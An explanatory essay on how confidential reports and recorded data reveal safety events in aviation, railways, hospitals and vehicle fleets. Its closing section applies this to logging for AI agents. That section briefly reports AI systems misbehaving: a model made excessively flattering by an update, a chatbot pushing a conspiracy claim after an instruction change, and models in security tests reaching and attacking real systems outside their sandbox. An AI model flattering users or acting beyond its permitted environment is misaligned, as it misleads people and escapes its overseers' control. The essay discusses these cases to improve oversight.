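Decades ago, airlines had to learn how to check their crews' flying without punishing them for what they found. Several large European airlines began flight data monitoring in the 1970s, routinely analysing recordings from ordinary flights, according to *Breaking the Silos* (2024), a guide to good practice from the industry's European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum. ICAO later adopted a monitoring standard for aeroplanes over 27,000 kg. The FAA confirmed in a 2026 filing that monitoring is still voluntary in the United States, where it is called flight operational quality assurance (FOQA).

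### From one fast approach to a correction

In an invented example, a controller asks an airliner's crew to keep their speed up on approach because another aircraft is close behind. The crew slow down late, pass 500 feet at 25 knots above the correct approach speed, and land safely.

The airline first downloads the flight's data, usually from a quick access recorder, which stores much the same parameters as the crash recorder but is easier to reach. Software then compares the data with set limits. Data4Safety's *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022), from a European data-sharing programme, sets 12 criteria for an unstable approach, based on measures such as speed, descent rate, engine thrust and alignment with the runway. One is flying more than 20 knots too fast for three seconds. Between 1,000 and 500 feet, an approach must meet three criteria to count as unstable,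 but below 500 feet one is enough. The software would therefore flag the invented flight.

An analyst has to check that the event is real. Some aircraft don't record a reliable reference speed for the approach, so the airline must estimate it from the aircraft's weight and flap setting. The limits can also be too strict. Data4Safety tested its criteria on about 1.4 million flights and found that flagging a descent of 1,000 feet per minute for three seconds, instead of 1,200 for five, produced many false alarms.

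The analyst must also judge how serious the event was, because the software's ranking can mislead. *Breaking the Silos* compares two landings that touched down too far along the runway, where an analyst following the software's ranking would have dealt with the less dangerous one first. The software coded a landing in Dubai red because the aircraft touched down more than 1,050 metres past the threshold, but the runway was dry, there was a headwind and 3,255 metres of runway remained. It coded a landing in New Delhi amber for a touchdown at 1,033 metres, but that aircraft was near its maximum landing weight, with an 11-knot tailwind and 1,937 metres left. The long touchdown in New Delhi used up the calculated stopping margin of 215 metres, and the crew had to take over the braking manually.

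At this point the airline knows how the aircraft flew but not why. According to AOPA, only the gatekeeper, usually a pilots' union representative, can see the date, flight number and other details that would identify the crew. In this invented example, the gatekeeper contacts the crew and learns about the controller's request, which the flight data could not show.

The crew may also have filed a safety report. The airline can match it to the recording if both contain the date and time of departure and either the flight number or the aircraft's tail number. The controller may have reported the same event too. In the US, the Confidential Information Share Program lets airlines and the FAA look at pilots' and controllers' reports together. The controllers' union has agreements for this with 35 airlines.

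The gatekeeper protects the crew by controlling their managers' access to the recording. Matching a report to a recording is the step most likely to expose the crew, because anyone with a roster can use the flight number and date to find both names. It also links a frank account of a mistake to a precise measurement of it. The European forum warns airlines to take care with any combination of data that could reveal who was flying. It is safest for the gatekeeper to match the two sources, then delete the flight number, date and names before passing the combined record to the analysts. Matching has to come first because nobody can reliably match the sources without those details.

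One airline may see only a few fast approaches at a given airport and attribute them to individual crews. If twenty airlines each see a few, the controllers' speed instructions become a more likely cause. ASIAS, the US data-sharing programme, is designed to find such patterns. MITRE, which runs the analysis, removes identities from what members send, pools the data, and adds radar, weather and airport information. Members see the results on dashboards. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, even in its early days the programme could search flight data and written reports together across several airlines. It had 42 participants in 2012 and more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines.

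The FAA sees FOQA data only in this pooled, de-identified form. Its *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) describes the purpose as monitoring national trends so that the agency can direct its resources to the greatest risks. On the invented flight, the right correction would be to change the speeds that controllers ask for, and retraining the crew would not address the problem.

The European forum describes a real case of an airline whose aircraft too often climbed quickly just before levelling off, which risks overshooting the assigned altitude. A team from the safety, operations and training departments studied the flight data alongside reports of altitude deviations, interviewed crews, and asked other airlines what they did. The airline then told the non-flying pilot to call out "2 TO GO" 2,000 feet before the level-off. It kept measuring climb rates to see whether crews were slowing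 their climb in time.

### What each source misses about unstable approaches

An approach is unstable if the aircraft is too fast, too high, out of line with the runway or not properly set up to land. Most airlines tell crews to go around in that case, which means to climb away and try again. *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts*, by the airlines' trade body IATA, lists unstable approaches as a contributing factor in 26% of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020.

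When the Flight Safety Foundation published Blajev and Curtis (2017), *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, it announced that about 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews go around in only about 3% of those. Out of 10,000 approaches, about 400 would be unstable, and crews would abandon 12 of them and continue the other 388. *The Automatic Identification of Unstable Approaches from Flight Data* cites earlier work that puts the share of go-arounds below 5%. A safety manager at KLM Cityhopper, quoted by FlightGlobal, estimated that there were roughly 1,000 unstable approaches a day.

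The 4% depends on where analysts set the limits, so comparing rates from different programmes is risky. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that a programme for corporate aircraft recorded unstable approach events at a rate of 12.8% in 2006 and 4.5% in 2009. Crews may have improved, but more operators joined between those years, so the later figure covers a different group of pilots.

None of these figures shows how many unstable approaches the crews reported. The nearest evidence comes from rarer, more dangerous events in which an aircraft descends too early and a warning system tells the pilots to pull up. Honeywell makes these systems and reads their memory when airlines send them in for repair or upgrade. It found 224 such events in nearly 24.4 million flights between 2000 and 2015, or about one in 109,000, and described them as "mostly unreported" by pilots or controllers. 50SKYSHADES's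 *Hazardous Airliner Landings Are Rare, Data Show, but Pilot Reporting Lags*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal article, adds that Honeywell had held back the data partly to avoid antagonising pilots' unions. Honeywell profits from evidence that its product prevents crashes, and it gave no exact reporting rate. But if crews often don't report a warning that they are about to hit the ground, they probably report unstable approaches even less often.

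Fear of punishment only partly explains why people don't report events. The European forum notes that people tend to stop reporting a recurring problem after the first few times, because they have got used to it or assume that everyone knows about it. Crews may not bother to report an approach that was slightly too fast but ended in a normal landing. Airlines can look for types of event that are common in the flight data but rare in the reports, and ask crews why these no longer seem worth reporting.

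The reports still help explain the approaches they do describe. *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation utilising functional resonance analysis method* analysed 195 safety reports from one airline. Performance varied mainly in controlling speed, setting the aircraft up to land, managing the flight path and communicating with air traffic control. Flight data would show the first three, but exchanges with controllers would appear only indirectly, as a late turn or reduction in speed.

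Reports also expose gaps in the monitoring. If a crew reports an event that the software did not flag, the limits may be wrong, or the airline may have no limit for that kind of event. The clearest case is a near-collision, where the aircraft's own data may show normal flying and nothing about the other aircraft's position.

Curtis (2017) proposed to an ICAO meeting that airlines be required to use flight data to track how often crews go around when they should, and to set targets for it. Targets are less risky here than for report counts, because crews can't improve the figure by not reporting.

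### Estimating the events that neither source caught

An airline that has matched its reports to its recordings can estimate how many events appear in neither. Ecologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then estimate the total from the share of marked fish in a second catch. Public health researchers have used the same calculation on two lists of injured people to estimate how many road and workplace injuries are missing from official records.

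Suppose that in one year an airline has reports of 40 events and recordings of 100, and that 20 events are in both. The recordings work like the second catch. Crews reported 20 of the 100 recorded events, or 20%. If they reported 20% of all events, and that came to 40, there must have been 200:

*estimated total = reported × recorded ÷ in both = 40 × 100 ÷ 20 = 200*

The airline knows about 40 + 100 − 20 = 120 of these, so 80 were seen by neither source.

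| | Recorded | Not recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Not reported | 80 | 80 (estimated) | 160 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The estimate assumes that the two sources are independent, so that a crew is just as likely to report an event the recorder missed as one it caught. That is reasonable if the recorder missed events for reasons unrelated to the flying, such as a faulty memory card, but less reasonable if the software missed them because they fell just inside its limits. A mild event is less likely both to cross a limit and to worry the crew enough to report it.

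In that case the true total is higher than 200. Recorded events are then more serious than average, so crews report a larger share of them than of events in general. The airline overestimates how much its crews report and underestimates how much it is missing. Splitting the same invented events by severity shows how large the error can be:

| | Reported | Recorded | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
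| Serious events | 20 | 40 | 16 | 20 × 40 ÷ 16 = 50 |
| Minor events | 20 | 60 | 4 | 20 × 60 ÷ 4 = 300 |
| All events | 40 | 100 | 20 | 50 + 300 = 350 |

The numbers of reports, recordings and matches are the same as before, but the total is now 350 events, 230 of which appear in neither source. Almost all the extra events are minor. An airline should therefore estimate each severity level separately, although each estimate will rest on fewer matches, with only four for minor events.

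The estimate can also be too high. If crews mostly report what the recorder can't detect, such as other aircraft passing too close, there will be few matches. Matches can also be missed. If five of the 20 shared events have the wrong date on the report and the airline misses those matches, the estimate rises from 200 to 267. False alarms in the flight data also raise the estimate, since no crew will report an event that never happened.

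Even when every assumption holds, numbers this small leave a wide sampling error, roughly 145 to 255 around the estimate of 200 by the usual formula. No calculation can account for a kind of event that one source never captures, because there are no matches from which to estimate its share. Capture-recapture is most useful for showing that the 120 known events are a minimum and for giving a rough idea of how many more there might be.

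### The data before the Reagan airport collision

On 29 January 2025 a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The jet was about to land on runway 33, and the helicopter was on Route 4, a charted helicopter route along the river's east bank. A helicopter over the east bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have been about 75 feet below an aircraft on the normal approach to that runway, and closer if it strayed over the water.

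Pilots had reported close calls with helicopters near the airport for years, and radar had recorded thousands of encounters. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the investigators' final report, brings the counts together:

| Source | Period | What it counted near the airport | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar data, analysed by ASIAS | October 2021 to December 2024 | Airliner and helicopter within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 |
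| Same | Same | Within 600 feet sideways and 400 feet vertically | 210 |
| Same | Same | Within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 |
| Airline pilots' ASAP reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | Close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters | 85 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | Same | 26 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | Same | 90 |
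| ASRS reports | 1988 to 2024 | Same | 33 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | Any near miss | 0 |

The largest count averages 390 encounters a month, and its total equals 1.6% of the 944,179 commercial flights in and out of the airport during the period. These encounters were not necessarily all near misses that somebody should have reported. Controllers at Reagan relied heavily on visual separation, in which a pilot who can see the other aircraft agrees to keep clear of it, and radar data don't show when pilots were doing this.

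The two figures of 85 are a coincidence. The closest radar encounters happened about 2.2 times a month and ASAP reports arrived about 1.5 times a month, but these rates don't show that pilots reported most of the worst events, because the two sets may hardly overlap. Investigators had only de-identified summaries of the ASAP reports, and the NTSB could not rule out that reports in different systems described the same event. Nobody can do the capture-recapture calculation without knowing which events appear in both sets.

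Pilots and controllers explained in their reports what was going wrong. Pilots wrote that controllers had not warned them about helicopters, and controllers described the difficulty of handling helicopters and airliners at the same time. Some reports were about helicopters flying too high or sudden manoeuvres on the approach to runway 33. In April 2024 an airline pilot told ASRS about passing roughly 300 feet above a helicopter nobody had mentioned, and asked for better separation on that approach.

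Routine flight data were much less useful than the radar. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that first alerts the crew to nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, tells them to climb or descend. During a descent, it doesn't give climb-or-descend warnings below 900 feet, which is where the collision happened. About half the airliners using Reagan were not set up to record the earlier traffic alerts. ASIAS had identified some risk near two bridges further from the airport but could not detect the same pattern closer in. The rate of climb-or-descend warnings at Reagan was 13.9 per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7, so an analyst comparing airports by that measure would have had little reason to worry about Reagan.

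The radar data did not have this blind spot, but the FAA did not use them to track close encounters. One of its systems, ARIA, was designed to identify risky encounters automatically, and flagged 874 near Reagan between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, and did not normally look for voluntary reports about the same event. The FAA could most easily have combined its sources during these reviews. If a pilot had reported a frightening encounter that ARIA also flagged, and everyone involved had followed the rules, that would have suggested that the rules themselves were unsafe.

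PSA reviewed its pilots' reports and its flight data, but it had no access to the FAA's radar measures, and ASIAS data reached it three to six months late. It found no heightened risk of a collision with helicopters. The Army did not take part in ASIAS and had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data. Defence policy required one, but nobody had funded it. Radar data analysed after the accident showed that 260 of the 523 helicopter flights along the northern part of Route 4 in the 13 months to the end of January 2025 went above the permitted height at least once. A monitoring programme might have found this earlier.

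Some controllers had recognised the danger without this analysis. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, controllers in the Reagan tower formed a working group on helicopter traffic. The group proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. This didn't happen, and members recalled getting little explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark the danger areas as "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots were "associated with ground or surface movement". The FAA already had data that might have strengthened the controllers' case.

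The FAA removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts in March 2025, six weeks after the collision. Investigators still struggled to agree on how many close encounters there had been. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation by the head of the NTSB's safety data group, reports that early and later estimates conflicted and that there was no standard definition of an encounter. The NTSB has asked the FAA to adopt a standard definition and to publish a database of encounters that meet it.

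It also wants the FAA to promptly tell everyone involved in a close encounter, while the data are still available. Helicopter crews around Washington often did not know they had set off a warning in an airliner's cockpit. One operator changed its procedures after it found out.

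## How to tell whether the combination makes operations safer

An operator that changes a procedure after a close call has to find out whether the change worked. Fewer accidents would be the best evidence, but in most organisations accidents are too rare to show a difference within a few years. Managers therefore tend to rely on whatever they can count every month, and reports are the easiest to count.

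### Measures that mislead

The number of reports alone doesn't show whether operations are safer, because a rise may mean more danger or more trust in the scheme, and a fall may mean less of either. In *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019) followed this American scheme at four railways for five years each. Site 4 produced more than three times as many reports per 100 eligible employees as any of the others, but it was the only site where they found no effect on safety. Many of its reports gave little detail, apparently because employees wrote them mainly to avoid discipline. The share of survey respondents there who were willing to report fell from 82% in the first survey to 62% in the last.

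Counts of recorded faults can mislead in the same way. A train "runs through" a switch when it passes over a junction set for a different track, which can damage the switch and derail the next train. At Site 1, incidents in a category made up mainly of run-through switches rose from 0.3 to 2.8 a month in the company's safety database. The evaluators attributed the rise to better tracking, though the figures alone could suggest that driving had got worse. At Site 2, interviewees said crews used to try to repair damaged switches themselves without telling anyone.

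A reporting scheme can also directly affect the figures used to evaluate it. The evaluators decided against counting how many train drivers lost their certificates for speeding, because a C3RS report protects the driver from losing the certificate. The same objection applies to their finding that discipline hearings at Site 3 fell by 39%, from 3.3 to 2.0 a month, saving an estimated $890,000. The saving is a real benefit, but a railway that agrees not to punish people who report will hold fewer hearings even if nobody drives more safely.

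Reports to C3RS, like those to ASRS, fell sharply in the pandemic. They dropped by 64% between 2019 and 2020, according to *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024). The study also describes how automatic train control revealed speeding that managers had not known about. Once managers can detect speeding this way, they learn less from confidential reports about it, and the number of reports may drop while speeding stays the same.

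### Better measures

An operator with both reports and recordings can calculate the share of recorded events that staff also reported. Suppose recorded events fall from 100 to 80 in a year while the share reported rises from 20% to 50%. Operations have become safer, but the number of these events that staff reported has doubled from 20 to 40, so someone looking only at the reports would conclude the opposite. Analysts already need to match the two sources for capture-recapture estimation, so calculating the share takes little extra work. The share covers only events that the recorder can detect.

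The time from event to correction shows whether anybody is using the information. Multer and colleagues found that NASA takes 30 to 90 days to process a railway report, including a minimum hold of 30 days that makes it harder for a manager to guess who wrote it. The railway's review team may then not meet for some weeks. NASA can send an urgent warning within five days, so the long wait is partly deliberate, to protect confidentiality. An operator should also count uncorrected problems. If it takes a week to fix each of ten easy problems and leaves ten hard ones open for years, its average time for completed corrections will still be one week.

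How often a problem recurs after a correction is the most direct of these measures, but also the easiest to misread, because managers usually act after a bad year, and a bad year is often followed by an ordinary one. For example, a railway might put up a warning sign at a junction that had 16 signal violations in a year instead of its average of 10. If violations return to 10 the next year, that doesn't show that the sign worked. To judge its effect, the railway needs several years of earlier data, the number of violations per train movement, and similar junctions without the sign for comparison.

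Few C3RS railways could do this calculation. Multer and colleagues found that all but one lacked a formal way to track corrective actions. The exception, Metro-North in New York, had hired a manager for the programme and built a dashboard of its reports. The evaluators also classified 232 corrective actions from participating railways. Only 15.5% were engineering changes, while 43.5% were administrative or organisational and 27.2% were symbolic, such as signs. Signs work only while people pay attention to them, so a railway should measure recurrence for longer after putting up a sign than after replacing a faulty part.

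Whether a problem recurs at other sites also matters. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a trial at three terminals of a large freight railway, each with its own review team. One team replaced some outdated terminology at its terminal. When researchers asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it had not proposed a wider change. Its local recurrence figures could have been excellent while the hazard remained at other terminals. The evaluation covered how the trial ran, not whether it reduced accidents, and found that employees had little trust in the scheme.

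### How much harm hospital reports miss

The best-known estimate of the share of events that staff report comes from hospitals. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a study by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), estimated that these systems captured only 14% of harm to patients. HHS OIG first identified harm by reviewing the medical records of a national sample of patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. It then asked the hospitals for their incident reports on the same events. Levy (2012), in *Tracking Adverse Events*, points out that all 189 hospitals had a reporting system and that their administrators relied heavily on it to find problems.

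Fear of punishment doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap. Staff did not consider 61% of the events reportable, according to HealthExec's *OIG*, a trade-press summary. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but did not report this time. Staff reported only two of the 18 most serious events, which involved death or permanent disability. That 11% is close to the overall rate, so severity made little difference, though 18 is a small number.

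The inspector general reached a similar conclusion about hospitals' reports to state governments. Of all harm events, about 12% met a state's reporting requirements, but hospitals reported only 1%, according to HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting*. Hospitals' own systems had missed most of the reportable events, which suggests that hospitals failed to notice them rather than concealed them. Stronger protection for reporters would do little for a nurse who doesn't recognise an infection as reportable. A clear list of what to report would probably help more.

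Hospitals also rarely changed policy in response to the reports they did receive. Levy notes that 28 of 40 reported events led to an investigation and five to a change of policy. If those 40 events are 14% of all harm events, fewer than 2% of harm events led to a policy change. That is very low, even though not every injury calls for a new policy.

Medical records are a weaker check than a flight recorder because the staff who treat the patient also write the record. Harm that nobody wrote down would be missing from both sources, so the true share reported could be below 14%. The much higher share in a 2025 follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, doesn't show that staff have become much more willing to report, because it also includes events that hospitals found through other surveillance systems.

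### What the railway pilots achieved

The evaluation of C3RS by Ranney and colleagues goes further than most studies of reporting because it looks at accidents. It covered two freight and two passenger railways, and combined company accident records with interviews and staff surveys. The main results for derailments were:

| Site | What the evaluators counted | Before C3RS, or in low-use months | With C3RS | Change | Change in comparison area |
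|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Derailments due to human factors, per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41% | +9%, not significant |
| 2 | Derailments due to run-through switches, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | −30% | No comparison area |
| 3 | Yard derailments, per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | −20%, not significant | No comparison area |
| 4 | All derailments, per year | 22 | 15 | −32% | −40% |

Site 1 has the best evidence. Its comparison area belonged to the same part of the same railway, had similar staffing and traffic, and answered to the same senior manager. The railway had also made changes that could plausibly prevent derailments, such as adding a camera to the yard and fitting reflective markers to make a switch's position easier to see. The evidence is still open to doubt because Site 1 began with more than twice the derailment rate of the comparison area, so it had more room to improve, and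 because another safety programme was running there for at least part of the time. The cost of incidents at Site 1 also fell by 53%, but the fall was not statistically significant, and the evaluators had left out a month with a derailment that cost over $2 million.

The result at Site 2 depends on how the evaluators grouped the months. They counted a month as "high use" if employees reported at least one run-through switch to C3RS, and they grouped seven other months of the programme with the nearly four years before it began. This comparison gives some idea of what C3RS can do when people use it, but a railway that adopts the scheme will have months of low use too. The evaluators estimated that the reduction would have been close to 50% if the C3RS years had not been unusually snowy. Injuries at Site 2 fell by 18% in a similar comparison between periods of high and low use.

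At Site 4, derailments due to human factors fell by 41%, the same as at Site 1, although the numbers at Site 4 were small enough for chance to explain the fall. In the parts of the railway without C3RS, they fell by 39%. Without that comparison, the scheme could have appeared to work at Site 4. Ranney and colleagues treat the falls at Sites 1, 2 and 3 as supporting one another, but derailments can evidently drop by about 40% for reasons unrelated to the scheme, and neither Site 2 nor Site 3 had a comparison area to rule that out. The pilots therefore provide one fairly convincing result, at Site 1, and two suggestive ones, at Sites 2 and 3.

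Later data are inconclusive. Multer and colleagues found that railways in C3RS had lower accident rates than other railways in some cases, but not consistently over time, and they could not separate the effect of C3RS from that of other safety measures. Only 23 of nearly 800 American railways had joined by August 2022, according to *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), a report by GAO, which conducts audits for Congress. Because joining is voluntary, the railways that join may already take safety more seriously than the others.

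### Recorders in vehicle fleets

Road vehicles are easier to study because they crash more often. *Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders* (Wouters and Bos, 2000) reports a trial with 840 vehicles, 270 of them with recorders. Wouters and Bos matched each of seven fleets that used recorders with at least one similar fleet that didn't. Drivers in the recorder fleets received feedback on their recorded driving. The vehicles had 1,836 accidents in about 3,100 vehicle-years, or roughly 0.6 per vehicle per year, so most were presumably minor. Wouters and Bos estimated that the recorders reduced accidents by about 20% on average, though the effect varied with the type of transport and the fleet's previous safety record.

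This is good evidence by the standards of the field, because the trial counted accidents and had comparison fleets. But matching fleets is weaker than assigning them at random, because a company that agrees to fit recorders may also be stricter about safety in other ways. Drivers in one fleet also share managers and routes, so the trial is closer to seven comparisons than to 270. The trial did not establish how long the benefit lasts, and a report on it, *The impact of driver monitoring with vehicle data recorders on accident occurrence*, recommended research into ways of sustaining the benefit.

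The American study of cameras and coaching at two trucking companies, *Use of a video monitoring approach to reduce at-risk driving behaviors* (Hickman and Hanowski, 2011), also found a fall in safety-related events. Hickman and Hanowski counted events per 10,000 miles, so the fall can't be due to drivers covering less distance. But the count came from the same cameras that were meant to change the drivers' behaviour, a weakness that Wouters and Bos avoided by counting accidents.

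### Recorders in operating theatres

The Operating Room Black Box records video, sound and other data during surgery, and analysts then code what happened. *First-year analysis of OR Black Box study* (Mathias, 2020) reports results for 132 patients who had planned keyhole surgery at one academic hospital. The median operation had 20 errors, 8 events and 138 distracting sounds. Surgeons are unlikely to file 20 incident reports after an operation, so the recorder captures things that a reporting scheme would not, though a hospital would still have to work out which errors mattered. The study had no comparison group and did not test whether the recordings made later operations safer.

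In a later study, *The Operating Room Black Box*, Al Abbas, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) used the system to score how well surgical teams followed safety checklists in 3,879 operations between August 2020 and February 2022. Teams averaged 81% for completing the checklist and 84% for engagement, but only 67% for quality. A nurse ticking boxes on a form could not have measured engagement or quality, and these scores give the hospital something specific to improve.

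Al Abbas, Meier and colleagues then looked at whether checklist compliance was linked to the outcomes of 4,581 patients. Their study can't show whether recording helped, because all the patients had surgery in rooms with the recorder. Testing that would require data from similar rooms without recorders, or from the same rooms before the recorders were installed.

Cheney reports in the trade publication HealthLeaders that the equipment costs $100,000 per operating room. He quotes Jarrett of Northwell Health, a hospital group, who said that after a year the first team worked as if the recorder wasn't there. This is one person's impression, and staff might answer differently in a survey. Jarrett also said that the team turns the recorder on at the start of each case and off at the end. This control may help staff accept the recorder, but it makes the recorder less than fully independent of the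 people it records.

### Learning, being watched and being corrected

A recorder can reduce accidents in three ways. An organisation can learn from the data and fix a hazard for everyone. People may behave more carefully because they know somebody may watch the recording. A manager can use the recording to coach or discipline individual people. These effects need different policies, so an operator should know which one its recorder is producing.

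The timing of a drop in accidents, and which drivers it affects, can help show what caused it. If accidents fall as soon as the recorders go in, before anyone has analysed the data, people are probably reacting to being watched. That effect may fade once they get used to the device, as Jarrett's team apparently did. If only the drivers who received coaching improve, the coaching is more likely to be the cause. If a company redesigns a dangerous loading bay and accidents also fall among drivers without recorders, the company has learned something that helps everyone.

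Drivers in the fleet studies knew about the recorders and also received feedback, so the studies can't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of being corrected. A fleet could separate the two by fitting recorders to every vehicle and randomly choosing which drivers receive coaching. Both groups would know about the recorders, so any difference in accidents between them would come from the coaching. C3RS has no recorder of its own and protects those who report from discipline, so any benefit should come mainly from learning. In a simple case, a driver at Site 2 told managers about a damaged switch, and they could repair it before the next train arrived.

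None of these studies tested confidential reporting and recorders together, so none of them isolates their joint effect. A suitable trial would need four groups. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Accidents per year | No confidential reporting | Confidential reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings sealed except after an accident | 100 | 90 |
| Recordings analysed routinely | 80 | 60 |

In this example, reporting alone cuts accidents by 10% and routine analysis alone by 20%. If each had the same proportional effect regardless of the other, the group with both would have 100 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 accidents. It has 60, so the combination prevents 12 more accidents than expected from the separate effects. All four groups carry recorders, which keeps the effect of being watched roughly equal across them.

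Such a trial would be hard to run, because if staff at one depot learned of a dangerous fault, the company could not reasonably hide it from the others to preserve the comparison. It would be more practical to introduce reporting and routine analysis at different depots on different dates, in random order, and use the depots still waiting as the comparison. Sharing urgent warnings with every depot would make the estimated benefit too small, but that is better than withholding them.

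### Why the fall in airline deaths proves less than it seems to

Flying on an airliner is far safer now than it was in 1976, when ASRS began, but so much else changed around the same time that it is hard to tell how much confidential reporting contributed. Soon after TWA 514 hit Mount Weather, the FAA required large airliners to carry a system that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Over the following decades, airlines also got more reliable engines, better flight simulators, collision-avoidance systems and training in crew teamwork, and controllers got better radar. Airlines that joined a reporting scheme usually adopted most of these too, so there is no obvious comparison group that had everything except reporting.

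Reporting and recorders also helped to bring about some of the other improvements. If a pilot's report leads to a clearer chart, or a crash recording leads to better training, it makes little sense to divide credit for the lives saved between the report or recording and the change it led to. The report may have been needed to get the chart changed, and it saved lives only through that change.

Fatal accidents are now so rare that even a well-designed comparison could give the wrong answer. Suppose a group of airlines that would normally expect two fatal accidents in a decade introduces both tools. Even if the tools have no effect, there is about a 41% chance that the group will have one fatal accident or none in that decade, which its managers could easily mistake for success.

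Tracing individual hazards is more realistic. After the FAA corrected the two charts that disagreed about a holding pattern, an analyst could have used flight data to compare how often crews turned the wrong way before and after the correction. Collecting many such cases would show how many hazards the two tools had helped to remove, but not how many deaths they had prevented, because nobody can know how many of those wrong turns would have ended in a collision.

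## What to record when an AI system is in use

Researchers proposed flight recorders for robots before companies began using AI agents. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes the "ethical black box" proposed by the British researchers Winfield and Jirotka. The box was meant for a robot with an "ethical governor", a component that checks planned actions against ethical rules. It would store the governor's internal states just before an accident, so investigators could find out exactly why the robot had made the wrong decision. The paper also calls for a single compulsory standard for driverless cars.

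*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) builds on the idea by proposing a first draft of an open standard, for discussion, covering robots that interact with people. The black box is a device or software module that securely stores a robot's sensor readings, movements and control decisions to help investigate accidents and near misses.

This design suits a robot whose engineers wrote its rules. If a rule stopped the robot from catching someone who was falling, the record can show which one. An agent built on a language model has no such rule to log. The model calculates each word from billions of learned numbers, and nobody can yet reliably tell from those calculations why it produced a particular output. A recorder for such an agent therefore has to record mainly the model's inputs, its outputs and what happened next.

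Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues (2021) were more concerned with who checks the record. In *Governing AI safety through independent audits*, they proposed that independent auditors examine highly automated systems through risk assessments beforehand, audit trails during operation, and checks that the systems meet local legal requirements. This would give someone outside the company a reason to read the trail even if there has been no accident.

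### A record for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools. The software around the model, called the harness, passes it inputs and runs its tool calls, which are its requests to use those tools. The harness can log both the inputs and the tool calls.

In an invented example, an online shop lets an agent refund customers up to $100 without asking anyone. A customer writes that a $90 lamp arrived broken, and the agent refunds the money twice. An investigator would want this record:

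| What to record | Question it answers | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Model and harness version, with settings | Exactly which system acted? | The shop had updated the harness the day before |
| Instructions | What was the agent told to do? | Refund damaged goods, up to $100 |
| Inputs | What information did it have? | The customer's email and the order |
| Outputs, including written reasoning | What did the model produce? | "The refund failed, so I will try again" |
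| Tool calls, including refused ones | What did it try to do? | A refund, a refused request to see payment records, then another refund |
| Permissions in force | What could it have done? | Issue refunds, but not read payment records |
| Human approvals | Who agreed, and to what? | Nobody, since each refund was under $100 |
| Results | What did the tools report back? | No reply to the first refund, success for the second |
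| Network traffic | What left the machine, and where did it go? | Two requests to the payment service |
| State of the environment, before and after | What actually changed? | The customer's card received $180 |

The refused call is the most important entry here because it shows that the agent tried to check whether the first refund had gone through but lacked permission. Without that entry, the agent would seem to have carelessly repeated a payment. The shop could prevent duplicate refunds by letting the agent read the payment status, or by having the payment service reject a second refund for the same order. The approvals entry shows another fault, since the $100 limit applied to each refund and not to the order.

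Versions matter because an agent's behaviour can change even when the business using it has changed nothing. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which said that several changes that each looked beneficial on their own may have combined to cause the problem. The next month, a change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator could not have found either cause from the users' messages alone.

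The harness needs a version history too. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a hypothetical company that pays for a safety test of an AI system and learns three months later that the tester had misconfigured the harness. The tester can identify the affected runs only if it stored the configuration with each one. Large reviews also require stored records. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in the summer of 2026 and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems.

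Instructions and the environment need separate entries because they may not match. In a test that the security company Irregular ran for OpenAI, the instructions described an environment without internet access, but the model could reach the internet. According to SC Media, the target's made-up name happened to match that of a real website, which the model then attacked. A record of the instructions alone would suggest that the test was safely isolated. Aircraft recorders store the pilots' inputs separately from the movement of the control surfaces for much the same reason.

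The permissions entry should show what the agent was allowed to do when it acted, which may differ from what it was allowed to do when the company installed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* recommends storing the decision to allow each action, the version of the policy behind it and any human approval. Separate software, not the model, should decide whether to allow an action. An approval is weak evidence unless the record includes what the approver saw, because someone who clicked "approve" beside "issue refund" may never have seen the amount.

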